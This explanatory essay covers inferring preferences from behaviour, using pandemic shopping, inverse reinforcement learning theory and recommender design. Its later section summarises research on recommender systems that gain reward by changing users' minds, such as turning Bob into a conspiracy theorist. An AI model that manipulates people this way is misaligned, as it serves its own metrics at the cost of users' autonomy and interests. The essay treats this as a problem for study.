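When there are too many explanations, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). A program for a believable pair already contains enough information to produce the behavior, and a few extra lines turn that behavior into any of the three absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish even what a person wants from its opposite.

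Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that believable pairs are more complex than the absurd ones. A believable pair has to specify how strong each bias is, and for whom. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account is very short.

Watching the person in more environments does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them.

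Hardly anyone would believe the three absurd accounts, so a modest assumption is enough to dismiss them. It is harder to choose between two sensible accounts that fit the same orders. In the grocery example, the customer who still orders delivery 31% of the time may have come to like a familiar service, which makes the 1.2 part of her reward. Or she may never reconsider, even though she would be happier in the shop, which makes the 1.2 an error of her planner.

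### What a second environment adds

A shock can reveal preferences that calm years cannot. Before 2020 the customer had no reason to think about infection when she went shopping, so no number of orders could show how much she minded it. Write

v = taste + weight × risk,

and set the risk to 0 before the pandemic and 1 in lockdown. If her taste and the weight stayed the same throughout, the first period gives a taste of −2 and the second a weight of 3. The model can now predict a situation that has not yet occurred. At half the lockdown risk, v would be −0.5 and she would choose delivery 38% of the time.

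Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the same reward governs behavior in two sufficiently different environments, an observer who knows the behavior in both can determine the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. If no single reward fits both, either the assumption of fixed goals or some other part of the model is wrong. In the proof, n situations and k possible actions give n × k equations across the two environments. The unknowns are the 2n values of the two functions V, so three or more actions give more equations than unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to agents who differ only in how much they care about the future.

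The size of the shock matters because nobody knows the probabilities exactly. If infection risk had risen only to 0.05, the customer's chance of choosing delivery would have risen from 11.9% to 13.6%, which could easily be noise. The pandemic was a good experiment in this respect because its larger shock was easier to distinguish from noise. But lockdown also removed options, and Cao and colleagues point out that nobody can learn the reward of a situation the agent never reaches. Because every dining room was closed, the records of April 2020 contained no new information about how much people liked eating in one.

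The argument also needs the goals to be the same in both environments. If the customer's taste moved by an unknown amount d when lockdown began, the lockdown orders show only that

d + weight = 3,

which is the original problem again. In the general version, each environment then has its own reward, and the observer can again choose each V freely.

A third period, with half the risk, can help distinguish a change in taste from a change in circumstances. If the customer's taste has not changed, she should choose delivery 38% of the time. If d is 1.2 and the weight on risk is 1.8, v is 0.1 and she should choose delivery 52% of the time. This comparison works only if her taste does not change again and someone has measured the risk as she perceives it. Even then, a habit worth 1.2 could equally produce the 52%.

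Researchers can infer an agent's preferences much better when they can design the environments it acts in. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that a small number of well-chosen experiments can recover an agent's reward as fully as is theoretically possible. The pandemic was not a designed experiment, and it changed infection risk, incomes, opening hours and beliefs in the same few weeks.

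### Rewards that change over time

Several recent methods drop the assumption of fixed goals. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow a different reward at every step. This makes the ambiguity worse, because V can now also differ at every step. They assume that goals rarely change, so among the explanations that fit, they look for the one with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backward from the last observation, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the fewest possible switches and test it in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes.

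For the grocery customer, the number of switches depends on what the modeler records. If the modeler includes infection risk as part of the situation, one reward explains both periods. If the modeler leaves it out, the algorithm has to infer a switch when lockdown begins, and another if she later returns to the shop. Shehab and colleagues list environmental conditions, along with changing preferences, among the reasons a reward may change, so a switch in their sense is not necessarily a change in what anyone values.

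*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) deals with agents that alternate between several goals, which standard methods merge into one. A small neural network with a memory tracks how the agent's history affects its switches. In one test, a simulated agent changed its goal according to a hidden counter, much as an animal stops eating when it is full. A household that buys toilet paper until its cupboard is full could be switching goals in the same way, without any change in its lasting preferences.

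A third approach tracks a change without identifying its cause, as the Kalman filters did for electricity demand. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses corrections that never shrink, so its estimate can follow a reward that jumps without warning.

### Asking about beliefs and constraints

Instead of inferring beliefs and constraints from behavior, researchers can ask about them. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Actions, Beliefs, Constraints and Risk Tolerance During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 5,500 American adults in five weekly waves in April 2020. They asked about each part separately:

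- Actions: whether people avoided large gatherings, worked from home, stopped seeing friends or wore a mask.
- Beliefs: how likely they thought they were to catch the virus, how many Americans would die by July 1, and how well the restrictions worked.
- Constraints: why they had not taken a given precaution. "My employer did not give me the option" counted as a constraint, but not liking to work from home did not.
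- Risk tolerance: how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10.

The survey answers help explain a pattern in location data from more than 35 million smartphones. People in counties with more poverty reduced their trips less than people in otherwise similar counties. Poorer respondents were more likely to say that they could not isolate or work from home. They also expected fewer deaths and had less faith in the restrictions, so both constraints and beliefs probably played a part. Overall, 19.3% of respondents who still went out to work gave a constraint as the main reason. An analyst with only the phone data might conclude that poorer people cared less about infection.

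Democrats took more precautions than Republicans, and women took more than men. When Fan and colleagues compared people with similar beliefs, the party difference largely disappeared, except for masks, but several of the differences between women and men remained. On the risk scale, women scored 0.88 points lower than men, and Democrats scored 0.47 points lower than Republicans.

The two parties' supporters may have differed in preferences as well as beliefs. Fan and colleagues warn against reading their result as causal, since people may adopt beliefs that justify what they already want to do. An experiment described in IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, supports this caution. In it, 819 Trump and Clinton voters played a game in which a riskier choice paid more but could "infect" the player, who then lost bonus earnings. The researchers concluded that the political divide also reflected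 differences in risk tolerance and in concern for others.

The April survey compares different people at one time. It can show that one group felt more constrained than another, but not whether anyone's preferences had changed since February.

### Needs in search logs

Search logs do cover the months before the pandemic. Suh, Horvitz and colleagues (2020), in *Population-Scale Study of Human Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used over 35 billion searches on Microsoft's Bing from the first seven months of 2019 and 2020. They sorted searches into 79 kinds of need under five headings based on Maslow's hierarchy, using keywords and the pages people clicked on. About 9% of searches matched at least one. For each need they calculated

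C = log₂(E₂₀₂₀,after / E₂₀₂₀,before) − log₂(E₂₀₁₉,after / E₂₀₁₉,before),

where E is the need's share of searches, "before" is January 6 to February 23, and "after" is a later date. The second term removes the usual seasonal change. If searches for garden tools double every spring but quadrupled in 2020, C is 2 − 1 = 1, which means they doubled relative to a normal spring.

Searches that led to a shopping site for toilet paper peaked on March 16, at about 128 times the expected level. In the first four weeks of the pandemic period, wedding purchases fell by 64% and visits to job search sites by 34%. Searches under "self-actualization" rose by 23% overall, helped by cooking and gaming, although the researchers had expected people to search less for personal growth as they attended to basic needs.

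These figures are hard to interpret as changes in what people wanted. Couples could not hold large weddings, whether or not they still wanted to. Searches about domestic violence fell by nearly 37% and then stayed about 16% below normal, although stress and confinement had probably made violence more likely. Suh and colleagues suggest that victims may have been unable to search safely with the abuser at home. A model that used searches to measure need would have estimated that fewer people needed help.

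The researchers distinguish the needs people express in searches from their underlying needs, and say that some of the changes reflect activities moving online. Human raters judged 97% of the category labels correct, but this shows only what the searches were about, such as toilet paper, and not why people made them. The comparison with 2019 has a similar limit. It removes seasonal effects, but C still includes the effects of everything that was new in 2020, including closed shops, lost jobs, fear and any change in values.

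Outside records can sometimes help show whether people's preferences or their circumstances changed. Unemployment searches rose and fell almost exactly with official claims for benefits (a correlation of 0.996), so they reflected lost jobs rather than curiosity. But they stayed about 25% higher than the claims, relative to pre-pandemic levels. Suh and colleagues connect this gap to confusing rules and rejected applications, which made people search again.

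### Behavior after the constraints lift

The most obvious test is to wait until shops and restaurants reopen, because people's choices then depend more on what they think and want. While everyone has to stay at home, the fact that someone does so is little evidence of their preferences. *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors*, which analyzes a survey from the pandemic, found that people who thought they faced a higher risk of infection avoided more economic activities, but that this link was weaker where the government restricted those activities.

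Restaurant delivery is a real counterpart to the grocery example. According to FoodService Director, an early version of a study by Oblander and McCarthy found that US delivery sales rose from $22.7 billion in 2019 to $50.6 billion in 2020. The study attributed 69% of the growth, about $19 billion, to the pandemic. Most of the growth came from existing customers. Staying at home more reduced sales, but restrictions on dining in increased them and were the main cause of the surge, so the researchers expected sales to fall if restaurants reopened.

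For the later version, Oblander and McCarthy (2022), in *Persistence of Consumer Lifestyle Choices*, divided customers' behavior into three effects: when they joined, how long they had been customers, and the calendar date. This helps to separate a change in existing customers' behavior from an influx of new customers with different habits. It can't do so completely, because

date joined + time as a customer = today's date.

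If spending rises steadily, the data alone cannot show how much of the trend comes from each effect, so the researcher has to add an assumption.

Their main finding, as WARC (2022) summarizes it, was that the shift to delivery was unlikely to last for most people, except possibly those who had used it before the pandemic. Yet Marchesi (2024), in *Pandemic-Related Increase in Consumer Restaurant Spending Using Mobile Apps Continued Through 2022*, found that Americans' spending at restaurants through apps stayed high after most restrictions had ended. Both findings can be right, because app spending includes meals that people pick up themselves, and total spending can stay high even if many individuals return to their old habits. Neither finding shows that people came to like restaurant food at home more than before.

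If behavior persists after constraints have really gone, current constraints cannot fully explain it. Beliefs may outlast the constraints. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman extended their survey to 13,334 responses by February 2021. Differences between Democrats and Republicans in behavior and beliefs persisted after most stay-at-home orders had ended, even among people at high risk of severe illness. These differences were largely absent among people who followed news outlets from both sides, which suggests that information mattered, although people who choose such a mix of news may differ in other ways.

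Persistence also does not distinguish a new taste from a habit or a newly learned skill, but an interruption might. Suppose the delivery service closes for three months. If the grocery customer goes back to choosing it 12% of the time when it reopens, her 31% rate was probably a habit. If she returns to 31%, the rate more likely reflected a taste or something she had learned.

### Differences by exposure

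Another test compares people whom the crisis affected to different degrees. *Risk Taking, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Bu, Hanspal and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison among graduate students who were surveyed in Wuhan in October 2019, before anyone had reported the virus. Many then went home for the winter break and had to stay there when the city locked down. In the February 2020 survey, 47% of the main sample were outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Hubei had 66,300 cases at the time, against 12,600 in the rest of China. The researchers surveyed the students again in April, after Wuhan reopened.

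In February, students in Wuhan put 159.5 yuan less into a hypothetical risky investment than students outside Hubei, a gap of about half the average investment of 317.6 yuan. By April they had raised their investment by 101 yuan. Their belief in their own luck had also fallen, by 9.4 percentage points relative to the other students. That belief and the amount of risk they planned to take in the following year both stayed low into April. General willingness to take risks, by contrast, fell by about 12% on average, with little difference between places.

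Bu and colleagues conclude that the pandemic as a whole changed general risk preferences, while personal exposure changed behavior mainly through people's beliefs about their own prospects. Comparing Wuhan with the other provinces excludes causes that affected everyone equally, such as national news, but it also misses any change that everyone shared. That comparison alone would have shown almost no change in general risk preferences, although they had fallen everywhere.

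We also can't tell from a difference between places which part of exposure mattered, because students in Wuhan faced more infections, a stricter quarantine and probably more frightened relatives all at once. April was too soon to tell whether the remaining differences would last.

### Unrelated choices

A value such as security affects many kinds of choices. If the grocery customer now cares more about safety in general, she might also buy more insurance or drive more slowly. A habit of ordering groceries should affect neither. A change that spreads to unrelated choices is therefore evidence against a narrow cause, such as one closed shop or one new habit.

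A change that spreads across many kinds of behavior may still have a broad cause other than a change in values. A person who has lost their job may cut back on restaurants, clothes and holidays at once, and one who thinks the world has become more dangerous may take more care everywhere. If the change does not spread, a general change in values is less likely, but a customer may still have come to like delivery itself.

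*Incentivizing Routing Choices for Safe and Efficient Transportation* (2020) shows how to build such a test into a survey. Under both pre-pandemic and pandemic conditions, participants chose among six ways to travel that differed in time, cost and infection risk. Because infection risk was a separate feature, the researchers could estimate its effect separately from, for example, a dislike of buses. If only infection risk had changed, people should have made the same trade-off between time and money in both conditions.

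Travel time became more important for two participants, the only two who had already had COVID-19, but two people are far too few to draw a conclusion from. A shorter journey may also mean less time near other passengers, so the virus could affect how people value time too. The survey took place during the pandemic, so participants had to imagine the pre-pandemic conditions.

### What people can report

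Of these tests, only asking people directly can show during the crisis what they believe and what prevents them from acting otherwise. A researcher could ask the grocery customer how she would shop if there were no virus. An answer near 73% would suggest a new taste, and one near 12% would suggest she was only avoiding infection.

But she may not know. To answer 31%, she would have to predict a habit she may not notice she has. She may also cite a constraint because it sounds better than a preference, such as saying that her job cannot be done from home when she just likes the office. Answers about preferences can also reflect people's incomes and fears, as they may have in the surveys that economists repeated during the pandemic.

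Direct questions are more reliable when researchers can check the answers against other evidence. They can verify the customer's claim that her shop has closed, and her orders after the risk ends can disprove a claim that only the virus kept her out of it.

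## 2022 to 2026: designing systems that learn what people want

A grocery app has to show a customer something long before anyone can tell whether she switched to delivery out of taste, fear or habit. Its designers cannot remove that uncertainty, but they can decide how much a few unusual weeks may change the app's model of her preferences, and how the app should use that model.

### Fast and slow parts of taste

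Recommender designers had a way to limit the effect of unusual days well before the pandemic. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million dated film ratings made by about 480,000 Netflix customers up to the end of 2005. He tried giving older ratings less weight, at various rates of decay, but predictions were best with no decay. Customers' tastes did change over those years, but each customer supplies so few ratings that discounting the old ones loses too much information. Old ratings also help identify similar films. If many people liked the same two films within a few weeks of each other in 2001, the films are probably alike, whatever those people enjoy now.

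Koren therefore kept every rating and split each customer's taste into parts that change at different speeds. The model describes films by a list of traits that it learns from the ratings, some of them recognizable, such as the amount of action. How much a customer likes a trait on day t is

taste(t) = lasting part + slow drift + part for day t only.

He split customers' general generosity with stars in the same way, because the ratings a customer gives on one day tend to cluster around one value. The customer may be in a good mood, or someone else in the household may be using the account. The model sets the daily part to zero for future days, but including it still improves forecasts because it absorbs the oddities of past days, which would otherwise distort the lasting part. With these changes, a model with 10 traits was more accurate than a plain one with 200.

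Much of the change in the data did not reflect changes in taste. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6, and a customer could use three stars to mean "fine" one year and "disappointing" another. One version of the model ignored personal taste and tracked only changes in films' popularity and in how customers used the scale. Its typical error was 0.9555 stars, close to the 0.9514 of Netflix's own recommender.

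A lockdown lasts for weeks and then ends, so it fits neither the daily part nor the slow drift in Koren's model. Koren suggested extra parameters for recurring periods such as seasons, though they did not help with the film data. A designer could add a similar parameter for lockdown, as Zimmermann and Ziel did for electricity. This suggestion is an inference from Koren's method, because his data end 14 years before the pandemic.

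Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) also model the reasons for a shift. Their method, causal disentangled recommendation, cuts each user's history into a few periods and assumes that tastes are constant within each. For period t it distinguishes

- E(t), hidden circumstances, such as a pregnancy or a big news event;
- Z(t), the user's tastes, which depend on E(t) and on the earlier tastes Z(t−1);
- X(t), the user's choices, which depend on Z(t).

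One neural network estimates the circumstances from the choices. Another uses the circumstances and the earlier tastes to estimate the new tastes, then uses the new tastes to estimate the probability of each choice. Two tables of weights sort tastes and products into categories, so a shift in one category has little effect on predictions in the others. For example, a customer who stops buying office clothes can still get the same recommendations for novels.

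The researchers trained on the first 80% of each user's choices and tested on the last 10%. The table shows recall, the share of the items users later chose that the model had ranked in its top ten.

| Data | Best other method | Causal disentangled recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Amazon books | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Amazon electronics | 5.1% | 6.5% |

These are relative gains of 19% to 28%. But the test dates differ from user to user, so the figures do not show how well the method performs when everyone changes in the same week. The researchers predicted the next period best by using each user's latest tastes, which assumes that the next period will be much like the last, and that assumption failed in March 2020. The method also estimates the hidden circumstances from choices alone, so it is still subject to the identification problem and may record a fear of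 infection as a taste for delivery.

Other work supports separating long-term from short-term preferences. *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences* (2025) compared a model of long-term taste with a model of the current shopping session, and each ranked some of the items people chose higher than the other did. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that learns where to divide a long history into consistent stretches, which improved accuracy on three data sets. *RaSeRec* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) stores past histories with what each person chose next, and looks up those most like the current user's. Engineers can update the store quickly, which would presumably help after a few weeks of lockdown, but on the first day the store would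 contain no lockdown histories.

Bae's *MEMOIR* (2026) tries to extrapolate changes in taste, which Koren had declined to do because it seemed too difficult. A language model summarizes each month of a user's purchases, and the system calculates the direction in which the summaries are moving and predicts the next one. *MEMOIR* tied with the best existing method on a standard measure of ranking quality, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641. Removing any one component changed the score by less than 2%, so it is unclear whether predicting the direction produced the gain over simpler models. Training also penalizes sharp turns, and Bae warns that this may hurt predictions for people whose tastes alternate, as with summer and winter clothes. The same problem could arise when a lockdown is followed by a reopening, because nearly everyone's purchases change direction sharply.

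### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose an app could predict panic buying exactly. It forecasts that a "selling fast" banner will raise today's sales of toilet paper from 1,000 packs to 1,500, and that the shop will then run out by noon. Without the banner, stocks will last until evening. The designers can't decide whether to show the banner from these forecasts alone. Even if they care only about their customers, they have to decide which of the customers' wishes count.

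A system that learns what people want could serve their present choices. A customer knows more about her own situation than an app's data shows, and she lives with the result of her choices. A household with a frail relative, for example, may have had good reason to stock up in March 2020. But clicks and purchases can be a bad guide even to what a customer wants now. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes a model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a platform treats engagement as a measure of benefit, and its users end up with very little benefit.

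A second possibility is to serve the preferences that people endorse on reflection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant could refuse because Alice foresaw this moment and decided how she wanted to handle it. But her order alone does not show whether she has reconsidered or is just hungry.

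Designers could instead serve people's longer-run interests, such as health and savings. People can endorse something on reflection because they are misinformed, and someone who spends the rent on masks will face the consequences next month. But somebody then has to decide what a person's interests are, and a designer who overrides a competent adult for her own good is open to the charge of paternalism. Companies also know little about their customers' lives and have money at stake, so a shop that hides cheap snacks for the sake of people's health may also be protecting its margins.

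The usual reply is that no app is neutral, because something has to come first on the screen and it will affect what people buy. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that most systems will change people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so ignoring the influence does not remove it. This reply is sound, but it is not enough to justify paternalism. Designers have to think about their influence, but they can do so without choosing customers' goals for them, for example by letting customers set their own limits, as Alice did.

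### Adaptive preferences

Present choices are also a doubtful guide when people have come to want only what they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour, though it has learned nothing new about them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

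People who have been poor all their lives may expect little and say they are content, so Amartya Sen thought satisfaction was an unreliable measure of how well they are doing. He proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of capabilities that every society should secure, including bodily health and the ability to form relationships. This approach can be defended against the charge of paternalism because people can decline the options they have. A person who is fasting, unlike one who is starving, could choose to eat.

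Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them. A diner who no longer cares for restaurants after a year of closures may have stopped wanting what she couldn't have, or she may have discovered that she loves cooking. A recommender that still shows her a few restaurants after they reopen lets her find out which, while one that drops them does not. Sen and Nussbaum wrote about far deeper deprivation than a year without restaurants, so applying their work to lockdown habits is a fairly loose inference.

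### When the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues formalize the disagreement between a person's present and past selves. They replace a single fixed reward function with a function R_θ that depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action by the system can change both the world and θ, so someone has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

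In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further showing at +100. Take doing nothing as worth 0 to the original Bob. Over three rounds, the totals are:

| Action in every round | Scored by Bob as he is in each round | Scored by Bob as he was at the start |
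|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both ways of scoring sound reasonable, but they lead to opposite actions. According to the paper, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time in effect use the first method, so they have an incentive to make people easier to please.

Scoring by the original Bob looks safer here, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and steer him back to those beliefs if he changed his mind. The paper calls this lock-in. Retraining may not help, because someone held in that state may keep asking for the same thing. By the same logic, a system that learned people's preferences in April 2020 and treated them as fixed would have tried to preserve lockdown life.

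The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
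| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favor clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

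ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, that rules out showing him anything. They conclude that all eight approaches either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

We can't answer the question from the numbers either. Suppose the system instead coaxes Bob into running, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on. The table would be identical, but many people would now side with the later Bob. Our answers differ because of what we think of the change and how it came about.

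### Changes that the system did not cause

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. The way a person's reward function would develop in that case is its natural evolution, and a system influences the person if

P(reward functions over time | system) ≠ P(reward functions over time | inaction).

A change in behavior caused by a pandemic counts as natural evolution, because it would have happened without the app. A company could separate this change from the app's influence by withholding recommendations from a random group of customers. Suppose delivery rises from 12% of orders to 31% in that group, and to 45% among customers who see recommendations. The recommendations then account for 14 percentage points of the increase to 45%, and everything else accounts for 19.

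The comparison would be less reliable in a real crisis, because if recommendations lead one group to empty the shelves, the other group finds them empty too. It is also unclear what inaction means for a shopping app, which has to show some products first. Customers' orders measure behavior, so the 14 points may not reflect any change in preferences.

The two kinds of change call for different responses. A company can only adapt to a pandemic, but it can stop pushing people in a direction they did not ask for. It should also be wary of treating satisfaction that its own recommendations produced as proof that those recommendations were good. Some changes have both causes, as when a crisis starts a surge and the feedback loop prolongs it.

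Most methods address either outside causes of changing tastes or the influence of the recommendations themselves, but not both. Lankireddy and colleagues point out that the work of Wang, Lin and colleagues is mainly about outside causes. Lankireddy and colleagues' own mathematical model doesn't include a crisis. It describes an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations pull people toward whatever it shows. Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes. But the more it shows people what it predicts they will like, instead of trying other things, the more it can polarize their tastes.

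*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated the feedback loop between recommendations and user choices, using Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 and music listening from 2006 to 2008. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume a wider variety. But when the researchers held constant how often users followed recommendations, each user's variety fell over time with every recommender they tested. Because the simulated users chose by formula, this is evidence about a mechanism, not about shoppers in lockdown.

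### Recording the date and the circumstances

Preference data are easier to reinterpret later if they include when and under what circumstances a person made the choice. Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better, and assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score of an answer. This is the same formula as for the grocery customer. Normally r does not depend on the date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) lets it change over time and gives older judgments less weight in training.

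Weighting people's judgments only by how recent they are can mislead a system after a crisis, unless the preferences people had during the crisis last. Suppose a company collects the same number of judgments every month for two normal years and then three months of lockdown, and gives each month 0.7 times the weight of the month after it. When the lockdown ends, those three months supply 11% of the judgments but about 66% of the weight.

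A record of people's circumstances would help in interpreting their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged answers in light of recent events they entered themselves and a profile drawn from their own ChatGPT conversations. So far the researchers have tested only how well a model predicts such judgments and have not yet used it to train an assistant.

Assistants that remember their users face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a user wanted groceries delivered in April 2020 to avoid infection, the memory "wants groceries delivered" omits the date and the reason. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests assistants on preferences that depend on the user, the context and the time, using four memory systems and four language models. Systems that search a store of memories rarely found a preference that applied. Keeping memories in a file worked better, but the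 assistants then applied preferences in contexts where they did not belong. Assistants therefore need to take the circumstances of a preference into account as well as record them.

Some tests also build in the assumption that newer preferences are better. One scoring guide in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats the updated preference as correct and the older one as outdated. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether assistants revise or discard old information, for instance when a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films. That makes sense for films, but if someone asked an assistant in April 2020 to stop suggesting restaurants, their earlier interest in restaurants could easily be the better guide two years later. Cases like this suggest keeping old preferences with a date attached instead of deleting them, though neither benchmark tests this.

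### Asking before acting on a new pattern

An assistant may miss a change in preference that the user hasn't stated. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates conversations in which an event in the user's life implies a new preference before the user mentions it. The researchers calibrated the simulation with data collected from real people over time. They connect the models' errors to earlier findings that language models favor old evidence over newer context.

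An assistant could ask about a possible change instead of waiting to be told. It is uncertain how much this would help, because real users may ignore the question or, like the grocery customer, may not know the answer. Questions are also a nuisance. Suppose a wrong decision about a standing order costs the customer 10, whether the assistant changes it needlessly or fails to change it, and a question costs her 1. If p is the probability that her new pattern will last, acting without asking has an expected cost of

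10 × (the smaller of p and 1 − p).

If her answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile whenever p is between 10% and 90%. Few patterns are that uncertain in ordinary times, but nearly all were in March 2020, so an assistant following this rule would have asked about nearly everything at once. It would make sense to save questions for decisions that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Uncertainty and reversible defaults

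A model can also respond to a break by increasing the uncertainty in its estimates. Electricity forecasters tested this by declaring a break in the Kalman filter, which helped in the first month of lockdown but made one model worse ten months later. Extending this to people's tastes is an inference. Forecasters observe demand every day, whereas a recommender gets little data on items it does not show. When its estimates are less certain, a recommender should probably show a wider range of items for a while, which would also reduce the polarization that Lankireddy and colleagues describe.

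Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PaperFlow*, built a more gradual response into a system that recommends scientific papers every day. It treats a reader's interests as stable, under observation, shifting or recovered, and a single click cannot move them from one state to the next. It also limits how much the weight of any topic can change in one round:

|new weight − old weight| ≤ ε.

If ε were 0.05, a topic would need at least ten days to rise from 0 to 0.5. One evening's curiosity would do little harm, but the system would take more than a week to catch up with a reader who really had changed fields.

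In a test with 24 simulated researchers over 50 days, PaperFlow scored 50.65 out of 100 for ranking quality, compared with 39.00 for the best of five other methods. Human judges also preferred its lists. The test compared whole systems, so it does not show how much the limit or the four states contributed. The simulated researchers' interests also changed according to prewritten plans, and the test did not simulate a lockdown.

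A reversible default would go further. The grocery app could preselect delivery for four weeks, then return to the old setting unless the customer objects. A mistaken default would then last at most four weeks. This proposal rests on design reasoning, not on results from these experiments. But people tend to leave defaults alone, so a month of preselected delivery could create the habit the app was meant to detect.

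### Human override

Companies used human override during the pandemic. American Express staff overrode certain fraud alerts, and Instacart made the thresholds for showing an item adjustable. These were emergency measures in live systems with no comparison group, so their benefit is hard to measure. Human intervention can also make results worse, as de Vilmarest and Goude's manual changes did in the electricity competition.

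Users can also override a system. PaperFlow's readers can see and edit their own profiles, and the system treats an edit as stronger evidence than a skipped paper. With a setting such as "delivery only while infections are high," the grocery customer could correct the system in seconds, whereas it might not infer her preference from a year of orders.

Such controls do not resolve Alice's case, because both of her instructions are overrides. She could decide in advance how to cancel the first one, for example by repeating the request a day later. The assistant would then be following a rule she chose, and she could still have her fast food tomorrow.
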